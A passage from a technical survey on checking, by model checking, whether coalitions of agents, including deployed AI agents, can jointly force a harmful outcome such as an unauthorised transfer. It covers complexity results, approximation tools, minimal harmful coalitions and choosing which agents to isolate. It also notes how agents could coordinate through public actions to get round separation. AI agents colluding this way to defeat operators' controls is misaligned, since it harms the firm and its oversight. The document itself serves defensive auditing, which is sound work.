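Belardinelli and colleagues prove that individual ability is decidable if all actions are public. Actions are public if, whenever the agents act differently in two states that one agent cannot distinguish, that agent can distinguish the states that follow. In poker and bridge, for example, the cards are hidden but every move is visible. Many auctions also have public actions, as do "blackboard" systems, in which agents read and write a public database.

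In such an arena, the starting state and the sequence of actions determine the whole run. Everyone sees the actions, so two histories that look the same to an agent can differ only in their starting state. However long the run is, an agent never has to consider more histories than there are starting states. In the Turing machine arena, by contrast, the outsider's choices keep producing new histories that agents 1 and 2 cannot tell apart.

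A deployment would meet this condition if every agent could see a complete log of every other agent's actions. The results of those actions can stay private. For example, an agent may read a confidential file while the others see only that it opened the file, as long as the file's contents were fixed at the start. But if new confidential messages keep arriving from outside, their arrival and contents count as hidden moves by the environment, and the decidability result no longer applies.

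The one-try account does not quite qualify, because Reader X can see that the money has gone without knowing whether the Payer submitted 0 or 1. A modeller could fix this by recording the last submission in the state and letting everyone see it.

Public actions can also serve as signals, like the routine report whose timing revealed x. If both Readers file such reports publicly and the Payer can wait for them, the Payer learns both bits and can submit the right digit. All three agents then have individual ability to force the transfer in the one-try version, without a supervisor or a message channel. The check would find this plan because the reports are ordinary actions in the arena.

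Belardinelli and colleagues show that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The result holds for a large language with complex goals and operators for individual, common and distributed knowledge. Model checking ATL* with perfect information has the same complexity, so hiding the starting state adds surprisingly little to the worst-case difficulty.

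### News that reaches the whole coalition

A third approach restricts only how outsiders share information with the coalition. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* considers agents who can show facts to one another or hide them again during a run. With unrestricted private channels, model checking is undecidable. It becomes decidable for formulas about a coalition A if, whenever an outsider shows something to one member of A, all the other members see it too.

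This rule prevents an *information fork*, in which two members receive different private information from outside and neither learns what the other received. Coulombe and Lynch's game has a fork in every round. The paper allows forks only at the start, where they are harmless because there are finitely many starting states, so the two Readers may begin with different bits. If the bits kept changing and each Reader saw only its own, the system would fall outside the decidable class.

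In a deployment, this would mean a shared inbox for the coalition. Each agent could have its own confidential instructions, but every later email, search result or database response from outside would have to reach all the members. Members could still keep private notes. Under a fixed joint plan, the starting state and the contents of the inbox determine what each member writes, so the notes cannot start a new fork. This condition is less demanding than a public log because outsiders need not see the inbox or what the members do.

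The paper applies the method to collusion against a distance-bounding protocol, which checks that the holder of a key is nearby by timing its responses. In a "terrorist fraud", a distant key holder helps an accomplice near the checkpoint pass as the key holder once, without giving the accomplice the means to do it again alone. The formula therefore needs one ability nested inside another: the two can get the accomplice through together without the accomplice gaining the ability to get through alone later. Checking F bad alone would show that the pair can get through, but not whether the key holder has to give away the key.

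## What the check costs, and cheaper checks that bound the answer

An algorithm that always finishes may still take too long to be practical. Its running time depends on the number of states in the arena, which can double with each yes-or-no variable added to the designer's description.

Suppose the one-try account has 30 Readers instead of two, each with its own bit. The account has over a billion starting states, but its description still takes only a few lines: 30 bits, the facts "paid" and "locked", and the rule that the money goes out if the Payer submits the XOR of all the bits. A model written this way is a succinct description. A program that used one byte per state to mark the states it had visited would need a gigabyte of memory, or a terabyte with 40 bits. Tracking belief sets could take far more memory, because the number of subsets of a billion states has about 323 million digits.

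A listed model also gets longer as agents are added. Ten agents with four actions each have over a million joint actions, and the list must include the result of each one in every state. "Polynomial time" on a listed model means polynomial in the length of this list.

### Guessing a strategy and checking it

A program can store a memoryless strategy as a table with one action for each observation. Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga describe the basic procedure in *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*. The program guesses a table, deletes all the coalition's other actions from the arena, and checks whether every remaining run reaches the bad outcome. The check is fast, but guessing the right table is hard because the number of possible tables grows exponentially with the number of observations.

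Deciding ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad for memoryless strategies with imperfect information is NP-complete. It is in the class NP because, whenever the answer is yes, there is a solution that a program can check in polynomial time, and it is among the hardest problems in that class. The perfect-information check is much faster because it can deal with the states one by one. Uniformity rules this out because the choice of action in one state can determine the choice in another. For example, if the Payer submits 1 in state 10 of the one-try account, it must also submit 1 in state 00, where that locks the account.

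Checking ATL formulas, which can contain several abilities, some nested or negated, is Δ₂ᴾ-complete on listed models. Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with a helper that instantly answers NP questions. The program starts with the innermost ability, asks the helper in which states it is true, and works outwards. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, prove that the problem stays Δ₂ᴾ-complete when the logic also has operators for giving agents new actions or taking actions away.

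### Short descriptions, long strategies

Tools such as the model checker MCMAS accept succinct descriptions, so bounds for listed models can understate how hard their task is. The table for a memoryless strategy may be exponentially longer than the description of the system. The single question ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad is in the class NEXP, because a program can build the arena, guess a table and check the runs. NEXP is like NP, except that the solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

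For formulas with several abilities, He and colleagues prove that the problem is P^NEXP-complete. This class contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve if it can call a subroutine that solves any NEXP problem in one step. Problems complete for NEXP or P^NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

The result corrects a 2015 paper in which Huang, Chen and Su classified the problem as NEXP-complete. He and colleagues found mistakes in both halves of the earlier proof. To show that the problem was at least that hard, Huang, Chen and Su used a formula about what a coalition can do in a single step. On the objective reading, only the action in the current state matters for such a formula, so a program can decide it with a polynomial amount of memory. To show that the problem was no harder than NEXP, they used a procedure that switches repeatedly between "there is a choice"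 and "for every choice", but a NEXP procedure can only guess once and then check.

The subjective reading, which an audit needs, makes even short plans hard to check, since checking formulas about single steps is already P^NEXP-complete (He et al.). Allowing the richer goals of ATL\* doesn't raise the worst-case complexity on succinct descriptions, where ATL and ATL\* are both P^NEXP-complete. On listed models, it raises the complexity from Δ₂ᴾ to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

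### What changes when members pool their observations

These results all apply to members who each act on their own observations. When members pool their observations, the coalition becomes a single player. The upper bounds still hold, because a program can guess one table that gives a joint action for each joint observation.

The hardness proof by He and colleagues does not show that nested formulas about pooled ability are P^NEXP-hard. In that proof, some coalition members each represent an unknown function and see only that function's inputs. If they pooled their observations, every function could depend on all the inputs, and the game would no longer represent the same problem.

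Even after merging, the single question is NP-hard with just one forgetful player. Suppose an outsider picks a condition from a list, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The player sees the condition and names one of its variables. It then sees only the name of that variable and has to say whether the variable is true or false. It wins if the answer makes the condition true. Without memory, the player has to give the same answer for a variable whichever condition it came from. It can therefore be sure of winning only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole list. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. If a short rule generates exponentially many conditions and variables, the question becomes NEXP-complete.

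A player with perfect recall wins this game easily because it remembers which answer the condition called for. But memory generally makes checking take more computation, because a program must track belief sets. The table gives the worst-case complexity of checking whether one coalition can force one bad outcome.

| Question | Listed model | Succinct description |
|---|---|---|
| Does some run reach the outcome? | polynomial time | polynomial memory |
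| Can the coalition force it with perfect information? | polynomial time | exponential time |
| Can it force it with pooled observations and no memory? | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Can it force it with pooled observations and perfect recall? | exponential time | up to doubly exponential time |

### A chain of easier questions

An auditor can often avoid the expensive check by asking easier questions first. For a fixed bad outcome and fixed starting states, each of these statements implies the next:

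1. The coalition has individual ability to force the outcome.
2. It has pooled ability to force the outcome.
3. It could force the outcome with perfect information.
4. Some run reaches the outcome.

Individual ability implies pooled ability because a supervisor can tell each member to do what it would have done alone. A pooled strategy is also a perfect-information strategy that ignores whatever the coalition cannot see. If a coalition can force the outcome, every run in which it follows its strategy reaches that outcome.

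A "no" to any of these questions therefore means "no" to every question above it. If no run reaches the bad outcome, no coalition can force it, so the auditor can clear every group at once. If a coalition could not force the outcome even with perfect information, it cannot force it by pooling observations. Both questions can be answered in polynomial time on a listed model.

Either of two conditions is enough for a "yes". If every run reaches the bad outcome, every coalition can force it, including the empty one. If a program finds a memoryless strategy that lets a coalition force the outcome, the coalition can also force it with perfect recall.

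The auditor should go through the chain separately for each starting state. Suppose the one-try account had a fifth starting state in which it was frozen and could make no payments. No coalition could then force the transfer from all five states, so a check that required this would clear every coalition, even though the three agents could still empty the account whenever it was not frozen.

The chain also applies only to questions of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad. In the "terrorist fraud", the accomplice must get through the checkpoint without becoming able to get through alone later. Giving the agents more information makes it easier to get the accomplice through but harder to keep him from doing it alone later, so a "no" under perfect information would prove nothing about the whole formula.

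### The chain on the transfer example

The next table applies these checks to the transfer example. The answers in the three columns after the coalition column are the same for both versions of the account and all four starting states. The last two columns give the correct verdicts for pooled ability with perfect recall.

| Coalition | Some run | Perfect information | Pooled, no memory | One-try, correct verdict | Retry, correct verdict |
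|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any without the Payer | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Payer alone | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Payer and one Reader | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| All three | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Checking with perfect information settles the four coalitions without the Payer, and checking for a memoryless strategy settles the coalition of all three. Neither check settles the Payer alone or the two pairs that contain it. For these coalitions, each check gives the same answer in both versions, even though the coalitions can force the transfer in only one.

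For the one-try version, the perfect-information check raises three false alarms because it assumes that the Payer knows both bits. The number of false alarms grows quickly with the number of Readers. With ten Readers, the check would flag all 1,024 coalitions that contain the Payer, but only the coalition of all 11 agents can force the transfer.

The auditor now has to run the exact check over belief sets for only the remaining three of the eight coalitions. The last two columns show the verdicts. Building the belief sets takes the most computation.

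The perfect-information check is also useful for testing safeguards. Galimullin and colleagues use the operators that give and remove actions to show that a program can check in polynomial time what agents with perfect information could still do after a specific change. If a coalition could no longer force the harm with perfect information, it can't force it by pooling observations either. Deciding whether any change of limited size would have the desired effect is NP-complete.

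### Deleting states that look alike

No algorithm always gives the right verdict on individual ability with perfect recall, so an auditor sometimes has to settle for an approximation. Catta, Ferrando and Malvone (2025), in *Reasoning about Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Strategies*, simplify the arena until hidden information no longer matters. When their program finds two states that a member of the coalition cannot tell apart, it makes two copies of the arena and deletes a different one of the two states from each. It redirects transitions that led to a deleted state to an artificial end state, and repeats the process until no such pairs are left.

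The program then checks two variants of each reduced arena:

- In the pessimistic variant, no facts are true in the end state. If the coalition can force the bad outcome here, it can also force it in the original arena.
- In the optimistic variant, every fact is true in the end state, including "bad". If the coalition cannot force the bad outcome here, it cannot force it in the original arena either.

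The members can tell all the remaining states apart, so an ordinary perfect-information algorithm can check both variants. In formulas with several abilities, the program marks the parts it has settled. It replaces each unsettled part with "on every run" to look for a "yes" and with "on some run" to look for a "no".

The method does not settle whether the Payer alone can succeed in either version of the account. It works from a single starting state, so suppose the environment chooses the bits in an extra first step. Each reduced arena keeps only one combination of bits, say 10. In the pessimistic variant, the Payer fails because the environment may choose one of the deleted combinations. In the optimistic variant, the Payer succeeds because submitting 1 works from 10 and the deleted combinations count as successes.

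When this happens, the tool can monitor an actual run of the system instead. A run that reaches the bad outcome shows only that all the agents together could bring it about, not what a smaller coalition could force.

Catta and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 generated arenas for each level of hidden information. The arenas had 10 to 50 states and 2 to 8 agents. The method reached a verdict in almost 80% of cases at every level. This figure counts only verdicts from the step with "on every run" and "on some run", which may be why it is no higher when the agents see everything, even though the full procedure can always decide that case. Some of the arenas resembled the paper's main example, a Mars rover whose mechanic checks one part before each mission. The tool took about ten minutes on a larger version of that example, with 300 states.

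The method was also compared with two earlier ones. Abstraction refinement merges states that look alike, while bounded recall limits how much the agents can remember. In the voting example, the question is whether two voters can avoid punishment by a coercer who waits several steps before deciding whom to punish.

| Method | Voting, 6 waiting steps | Voting, 10 waiting steps | Small rover example |
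|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting states | 3,294 s | 4,264 s | 0.4–1.0 s |
| Abstraction refinement | 135 s | 144 s | 2.0–4.8 s |
| Bounded recall | 3–18 s | over 2 hours | under 1.4 s with the smallest bound, over 2 hours with the next |

Deleting states was by far the slowest method on the shorter voting example, but it was the only one that answered all four rover questions. Abstraction refinement left one unanswered, and bounded recall with the smallest bound left two unanswered. An auditor can reasonably try several methods, since each gives either a correct verdict or none.

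### Searching for a strategy directly

Pilecki and colleagues built an early tool, SMC, that searches for uniform memoryless strategies. It starts with an empty strategy and adds an action only when the coalition reaches a situation the strategy doesn't cover. This way, it doesn't separately test strategies that differ only in situations that never arise. A faster variant chooses actions along a single path and leaves the coalition's other choices open. Any strategy it finds will work, but it may miss others.

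The test case is a game called Castles. Workers attack other castles or defend their own, and each castle can take three points of damage. A Worker sees which castles have fallen, but not how much damage the others have taken. The question is whether the Workers of two castles can bring down the third. The largest instance has seven Workers, an Environment agent and at most 8,192 states. The table compares SMC with the standard version of MCMAS, which lets strategies depend on the full state.

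| Agents | Perfect information, MCMAS | Uniform, single path, SMC | Uniform, full search, SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 s | 0.13 s | 0.8 s |
| 5 | 0.07 s | 6.7 s | 13.6 s |
| 6 | 0.25 s | 4.5 s | 72 s |
| 7 | 0.95 s | 3.4 s | 262 s |
| 8 | 2.0 s | 256 s | over 10 minutes |

The largest instance has about 4 × 10²¹ possible strategies, but the single-path search found one that worked within ten attempts. SMC did well here because a working strategy existed. To establish that none exists, it would have to use the full search and rule out every strategy. This seriously limits its use in audits, which need reliable negative results to clear groups.

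An experimental version of MCMAS that also looked for uniform strategies took 72 seconds with four agents and had no answer after two hours with five. Its task was harder, though, because it required a strategy to work from every state that either Worker considered possible, while SMC required it to work only from the actual starting state. With four agents, MCMAS therefore had 162 times as many paths to check. An auditor who used SMC would have to add a first step in which the environment chooses the starting state.

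MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams instead of listing the states one by one. These diagrams are graphs that test one variable at a time and reuse any parts that repeat. In the account with 30 Readers, 1 is the right submission in about 537 million starting states. A decision diagram can represent all of them with 59 test nodes, because after each bit it only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Some sets have no small diagram, and compact storage does not reduce the number of strategies to try.

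An extension called MCMAS-SLK checks strategy logic, whose formulas can name strategies, as in "there is a strategy for the Payer such that, for every strategy of Reader X, the money goes out". For memoryless strategies, checking such formulas is PSPACE-complete on listed models. On succinct descriptions, He and colleagues show that the problem is complete for AEXP(poly), a class that allows exponential time and a polynomial number of switches between "there is" and "for every".

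The standard version of this logic assigns a uniform memoryless strategy to every agent, including the outsiders, so it can raise a false alarm when an outsider could prevent the harm only by remembering what happened earlier. He and colleagues define a variant that leaves the outsiders free to do anything, and prove that it is no harder to check.

### Letting a language model guess

Since finding a strategy is much harder than checking one, a language model can propose strategies for a checker to verify without making the result less reliable. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B a description of an arena and a goal, and asked it for a strategy. The model checker VITAMIN then tested the strategy. If the strategy failed, the language model received an explanation and could try once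 more.

The strategies are short lists of rules, such as "if the bits differ, submit 1; otherwise, submit 0". The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true, and a bound limits the total length of the conditions. Earlier tools had to go through every list of rules within the bound.

On 1,411 test cases, the combined system was 92% accurate. In 41 of the 113 failures, the language model proposed a strategy that VITAMIN rejected, so these did not produce false "yes" verdicts. In the other 72, the language model found no strategy although one existed for agents with perfect information and no limit on complexity. Some of these may not be real failures, because there may have been no strategy within the complexity bound. The figures exclude 51 cases in which the language model ran out of space for its answer.

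The system handled an arena with 50 states and a coalition of 11 agents in about 200 seconds. NatSTV, an older tool that searches exhaustively, took less than a second with 6 states but timed out with 14. NatSTV does more work, however, because an exhaustive search can show that no strategy within the bound exists, which two failed guesses cannot do. Aruta and colleagues therefore rely on the chain for negative verdicts. If the coalition could not force the goal with perfect information and strategies of any complexity, it has no simple strategy either.

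Their arenas do not specify what each agent can observe, so a rule may depend on any fact about the current state. To look for pooled strategies, an auditor could allow only conditions built from facts that at least one member of the coalition can see. Every strategy made of such rules is uniform for the merged coalition. In the one-try account, all three agents together could then use the rule about whether the bits differ, but the Payer with only one Reader could not.

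## Finding every group that could cause the harm

Each check described so far tests a coalition chosen in advance, but an auditor usually doesn't know which one to choose. With n agents there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups. That is seven for the transfer example, more than a million for 20 agents and more than a billion for 30. If each check took one second, a computer would need 34 years to check every group for 30 agents.

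### The smallest dangerous groups

Most of those checks are unnecessary, because a harmful coalition that pools its observations stays harmful when more agents join. Every part of a harmless coalition is therefore harmless. The auditor only needs to find the *minimal harmful coalitions*, which can force the bad outcome but contain no smaller coalition that can. A coalition is harmful exactly when it contains one of these.

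In the one-try version of the transfer example, the only minimal harmful coalition is all three agents together. In the retry version, it is the Payer alone. Three larger groups are also harmful in the retry version, but only because they include the Payer.

The same information can be given as a list of maximal harmless coalitions, which are harmless groups that any additional agent would make harmful. *Computing the cheapest winning coalition in a multi-agent game* (Vanhée, 2010) uses both lists to speed up a search. In Vanhée's games, players see everything and move one at a time, but the reasoning depends only on the rule about larger groups, so it also applies to pooled ability. It does not apply to definitions under which the Cashier loses an ability when the Intern joins.

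### Ten Readers and a Payer

Suppose each of ten Readers sees one secret bit, and the one-try account pays out when the Payer submits the XOR of all ten bits. There are now 11 agents and 2,047 groups, and only the group of all 11 is harmful. Without the Payer, a group can't submit anything. If a Reader is missing, its bit could be 0 or 1, and the two cases need opposite submissions.

An auditor who starts with single agents and works upwards will find that all 11 single agents, 55 pairs and 165 groups of three pass, as do the rest of the 2,046 groups of up to ten agents. Measuring success rates would give the auditor no earlier warning. If the bits are random, a Payer that knows nine of them succeeds half the time, as often as a Payer that knows none. The success rate would be 50% for every group that includes the Payer until the last Reader joined, and then 100%.

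Checking the largest groups first is much quicker. One check shows that all 11 agents together can force the harmful outcome, and 11 more checks, each leaving out a different agent, show that no group of ten can. Every smaller group is part of a group of ten, so it can't either. Those 12 checks are therefore enough to classify all 2,047 groups.

### Finding the whole list

A system can have many minimal harmful coalitions, and they may overlap. The following procedure finds them all:

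1. Check all the agents together. If they are harmless, so is every other group, and the search is over.
2. Otherwise, go through the agents one at a time, and drop an agent whenever the rest are still harmful without it. What remains at the end is a minimal harmful coalition.
3. Pick a group that contains none of the minimal harmful coalitions found so far, but would contain one if any other agent joined. Check this group. If it is harmful, shrink it as in step 2, which produces a new minimal harmful coalition.
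4. Repeat step 3 until every group of this kind has passed.

At that point, any group either contains a coalition on the list or lies inside a group that has passed. Suppose there are m minimal harmful coalitions and s maximal harmless ones. Finding each minimal harmful coalition takes one check plus up to n more to shrink it, and each maximal harmless coalition takes one check. The total is at most s + m(n + 1), as long as the program stores its earlier verdicts. Every method needs at least s + m checks, because verdicts on other groups can't determine whether a minimal harmful coalition or a maximal harmless one is harmful. For the ten Readers, s + m is 12, so no method could have used fewer checks than the search from the top.

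Eiter and Gottlob's *Hypergraph Transversal Computation and Related Problems in Logic and AI* gives a different bound, s(m + n²), from the theory of machine learning. In that setting, a program has to work out an unknown yes-or-no function by asking for its value on inputs it chooses. An audit has the same form, with groups as inputs and "harmful" or "harmless" as values.

Both bounds are small only if s and m are small. In the worst case that Vanhée describes, any group of more than half the agents can force the harmful outcome and no group of half or fewer can, as in a majority vote. With 20 agents, there are then 167,960 minimal harmful coalitions and 184,756 maximal harmless ones, so the auditor would need at least 352,716 checks. If the agents are interchangeable, for example because they are copies of one language model with the same permissions and observations, 20 checks are enough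 because only the size of a group matters.

In Vanhée's experiments on randomly generated games, the number of checks needed to find the cheapest winning coalition grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, which is better than the worst case. Even so, searches on some games with 19 agents ran for days without finishing, and Vanhée acknowledges that random games may be a poor guide to real systems. Reusing earlier results made the search five to ten times faster, because if a coalition can win from a position, so can any larger coalition that contains it. The same holds for belief sets, so a checker for pooled ability could also save work by reusing results.

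An auditor might want to know only whether any group of, say, five or fewer agents could cause the harm, but this isn't easy to check either. Brihaye, Ghannem and colleagues (2008) prove in *Good friends are hard to find!* that deciding whether a winning coalition with at most k members exists is NP-complete.

### Whom to separate

An operator can also use the list of minimal harmful coalitions to choose which agents to keep out of the pool. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona, 2016) defines a *hitting set* for a family of sets as a set that shares at least one element with each of them. If the operator excludes a hitting set for the minimal harmful coalitions, the remaining agents contain none of those coalitions, so they are harmless however much they share. Such a hitting set is called a *separating set*, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it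 is also a separating set.

Suppose the one-try account has a fourth agent, Backup, that sees the same bit as Reader Y. There are now two minimal harmful coalitions. Both include Reader X and the Payer, and the third member is either Reader Y or Backup. The operator has three minimal options for breaking up both coalitions, which are to exclude Reader X, to exclude the Payer, or to exclude both Reader Y and Backup.

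| Keep out of the pool | Agents that may still pool | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Reader X, Reader Y, Backup | a way to submit |
| Reader X | Reader Y, Backup, Payer | the bit x |
| Reader Y and Backup | Reader X, Payer | the bit y |

Keeping out only Reader Y would not prevent the harm, because Backup could take its place. The groups in the middle column are the maximal harmless coalitions, because a minimal separating set always consists of the agents that some maximal harmless coalition leaves out. The search procedure therefore produces both.

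Biologists use the same method to stop an unwanted chemical reaction in a cell. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona describe how biologists list the minimal sets of reactions that can keep the target reaction going, then compute the hitting sets. Removing all the reactions in any one hitting set stops the target. In related work on signalling inside cells, researchers also score each option for its side effects. An operator also has reason to prefer some options over others, because isolating one agent may cost the firm much more than isolating another. The tool in *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets* (2025) can limit its list to hitting sets of a chosen size, those that contain chosen items, or those that are best by a given measure of cost.

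Agents kept out of the pool can still cause the harm. If any two of three agents can cause it, every minimal separating set has two members, and those two are dangerous if they can talk to each other. The operator therefore has to isolate them from each other as well as from the third agent. In the retry version, the only minimal separating set is the Payer, and isolating it does not help because it can cause the harm alone. The operator has to limit its attempts instead, which changes the arena and requires a new check. Isolating an agent does not require a new check of the others, because the original check already allowed for anything an agent outside the pool might do.

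An operator who already has a separation in mind doesn't need the full list. They can confirm or refute it with one check of the agents that may still pool and one check of each isolated agent. This can save a lot of work, because the list may be very long even when the remedy is simple. If each of the ten Readers had its own backup, there would be 21 agents and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal harmful coalitions, one for every way of choosing either the Reader or the backup from each pair. But there would be only 11 minimal separating sets, which are the Payer alone and each Reader together with its backup.

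### A tool that returns groups

*Group Synthesis for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Jones, Knapik and colleagues, 2013) presents a tool for this kind of search, built as an extension of the model checker MCMAS. The user writes a formula such as ⟨⟨Y⟩⟩F bad, where Y stands for an unknown group, and the tool returns every group for which the formula is true. It stores a set of groups for each state of the arena, whereas an ordinary checker stores only yes or no.

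The main test uses a token ring, a computer network in which the nodes pass a token around a circle. Each node has a "fault injector", an extra agent that can disconnect it, and the task is to find which groups can force a state in which every node is disconnected. The table compares the tool with a program that checks the groups one by one.

| Nodes | States | Groups | Groups that succeed | Group synthesis | One by one |
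|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,260 | 15 | 4 | 3.8 s | 3.7 s |
| 3 | 260,797 | 63 | 8 | 1,573 s | 1,597 s |

The smallest group that succeeds consists of all the fault injectors. Four groups succeed in the two-node network and eight in the three-node network, and every one of them includes all the fault injectors. Each network therefore has just one minimal harmful coalition.

The tool is hardly faster than brute force here because it still goes through every group. It saves time only when a formula contains several unknown groups, as in "X can bring about a situation in which Y cannot prevent the failure", because brute force then has to try every combination. On the two-node network, a formula with three unknown groups took the tool 8.8 seconds and brute force 426 seconds. On the three-node network, neither finished within an hour when the formula had more than one unknown group.

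For a single unknown group, the search from the top would need at most ten checks on the three-node network instead of 63, but it would not make the arena faster to build.

The algorithm that Jones and colleagues give also computes a different ability from the one they define. Their definition requires each agent's strategy to be uniform, meaning that its action depends only on its own local state. The algorithm works backwards from the bad states and, in each state of the whole system, searches for a joint action that is sure to lead to a state it has already marked. It can choose different actions in two states that an agent cannot tell apart, so for goals more than one step away it computes the ability agents would have with perfect information. The correctness proof is only a sketch, and it relies on the restriction to uniform strategies without showing that the algorithm respects it.

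The problem appears if the one-try account is changed slightly so that the environment sets the two bits in a first step and the Payer then has its single attempt. Each of the four resulting states has one submission that works, so the algorithm marks all four and then the starting state. It reports that the Payer can force the transfer on its own, although no uniform strategy achieves this.

The token-ring results probably still hold. Groups that fail even with perfect information also fail with less, and a fault injector that triggers its fault at every opportunity doesn't need to observe anything. But with the ten Readers, the algorithm would report the Payer as the only minimal harmful coalition. An operator would conclude that they had to restrict the Payer, when isolating any single Reader would also work.

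*Group Synthesis for Parametric Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (2012), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, shows how to find every group that has distributed knowledge of a given fact, such as a fault in a network. For the ten Readers, the smallest group it would find with distributed knowledge of the winning digit is all ten. The method handles hidden information correctly, but it doesn't determine whether anyone in the group can act on what the group knows.

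### Combining capabilities instead of observations

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proposes a much simpler model that leaves out observations, outsiders and the order of events. Each agent has a set of capabilities, and rules specify which capabilities together unlock others. In the paper's example of a travel agent, access to the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search together unlock price optimisation, which unlocks a hotel booking. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything you can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A program can compute it in time proportional to the total length of the rules.

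The modeller marks some capabilities as forbidden, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them. Spera's central theorem is that two safe sets can become unsafe when combined. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together unlock it. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, but two agents with one each can reach f together. This could not happen if every rule had a single precondition, because one of the agents could then reach alone any capability they could reach together. Spera acknowledges that the observation is not mathematically new and that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades.

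A coalition is unsafe exactly when its members' combined capabilities include a *minimal unsafe set*, which is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. This criterion uses the same logic as the list of minimal harmful coalitions, with capabilities in place of agents.

For the one-try account, a modeller could write the rule that reading x, reading y and submitting a digit together unlock the transfer. Closure then gives the right verdict for every coalition, but the modeller had to recognise the danger to write the rule. A search through belief sets finds the danger from the way the account behaves, and also finds that submitting alone is enough in the retry version. A "safe" verdict from closure is therefore only as reliable as the list of rules. Closure is better suited to following long chains of known dependencies through a large collection of tools,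 where a full arena would be too big to check.

Spera supports the model with data on 900 tasks from two public benchmarks for agents that use several tools. In 42.6% of the tasks (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench), at least one step required several capabilities at once. Rules with several preconditions are therefore common, and a map of one-to-one links would misrepresent many tasks. The rates do not measure how often a combination is dangerous, or how often the capabilities belong to different agents. For ToolBench, an automatic rule identified the dependencies. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 tasks by hand largely agreed, but Spera had not yet measured the rule's accuracy against an independent standard. Results for two further benchmarks were also still pending. Spera has a commercial interest in the method. The paper lists the address of a company, Minerva CQ, and states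 that a provisional patent protects the methods.

### Two theorems that fail

Spera claims as a theorem that the gain from adding capabilities is *submodular*, meaning that a new capability never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The three-capability example contradicts this. Adding u₁ or u₂ alone to the empty set gives a closure of size 1, but adding both gives a closure of size 3, because f comes with them. So u₂ adds one capability to the empty set but two to a set that contains u₁, which is the effect that the rest of the paper is about.

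The mistake matters because Spera uses the theorem to justify a greedy method, which repeatedly adds whichever capability brings the largest gain. With diminishing returns, this method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. Without them, it can do far worse. Suppose u₁ and u₂ together unlock 100 other capabilities but nothing separately, while d₁ and d₂ each unlock one. If two capabilities can be added, the greedy method picks d₁ and d₂ and gains four capabilities, when picking u₁ and u₂ would have gained 102. An auditor who looked for dangerous additions one at a time would miss u₁ and u₂ for the same reason that tests of small groups miss the ten Readers.

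Spera also claims that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given set B is a minimal unsafe set, which would mean that no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. There is a fast algorithm, however:

- Compute the closure of B and confirm that it contains something forbidden.
- For each capability in B, compute the closure of the others and confirm that it contains nothing forbidden.

Every smaller subset of B is contained in one of the sets made by removing a single capability from B, so no other subsets need checking. The check takes |B| + 1 quick closure computations.

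Spera's proof starts from the mistaken claim that recognising a single minimal hitting set is coNP-complete. The same method of leaving out one element at a time makes that easy too. The difficult problem is deciding whether a given list contains *all* the minimal hitting sets. Even that is probably not coNP-hard, according to *On the Complexity of Axiom Pinpointing in Description Logics* (Peñaloza and Sertkaya, 2010), because a known algorithm takes only slightly more than polynomial time.

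Spera is right that computing the full list of minimal unsafe sets can be hard. If each of 30 required capabilities came in two interchangeable forms, there would be more than a billion such sets. The task can also be hard for reasons other than the length of the list. Peñaloza and Sertkaya study the closely related task of finding every minimal part of a knowledge base that implies an unwanted conclusion. They cite a proof that, when part of the knowledge base is fixed, as the rules are here, no algorithm can always produce the list in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the list. The proof relies on the usual assumption that P and NP are different.

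Spera proposes computing the list once, in advance, and then looking up each coalition in it. But a lookup takes longer as the list grows, and the auditor doesn't need the list to judge a particular coalition. A single closure computation on the members' combined capabilities shows whether the coalition is safe. If it is unsafe, the auditor can find a minimal unsafe set by dropping capabilities one at a time, as in the search for a minimal harmful coalition. This takes at most one more closure computation per capability.

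## An earlier use: access rules tested against colluding users

More than twenty years before Spera's paper, computer scientists were using algorithms to work out what users of a shared system could do by combining their permissions. Guelev, Ryan and Schobbens (2004), in *Model-Checking Access Control Policies*, gave a procedure that decides whether a coalition of users can reach a goal, directly or indirectly, under a given policy. The goal is typically to read or change data. Guelev, Ryan and Nan Zhang used this idea to build a policy language called RW, for "read and write", and a tool called AcPeg.

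*Evaluating access control policies through model-checking* (Ryan, Guelev and Zhang, 2005) lists three kinds of flaw that are easy to miss when checking rules one by one. Rules that are sound separately can interact badly, users can collude, and a series of permitted steps can produce a result that no single step would. The last is a particular risk when users can change their own or other people's permissions.

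### What a rule looks like

An RW policy describes a system using yes-or-no variables. For each user and variable, one formula determines when the user may read the variable, and another determines when the user may overwrite it. These formulas refer to other variables, so changing one variable can change who may read or overwrite another.

The main example is a system for reviewing conference papers. A programme committee reviews the papers, and its chair assigns them.

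| Fact | Who may read it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| a is a reviewer of paper p | any committee member | the chair, if a is on the committee, or a while reviewing p |
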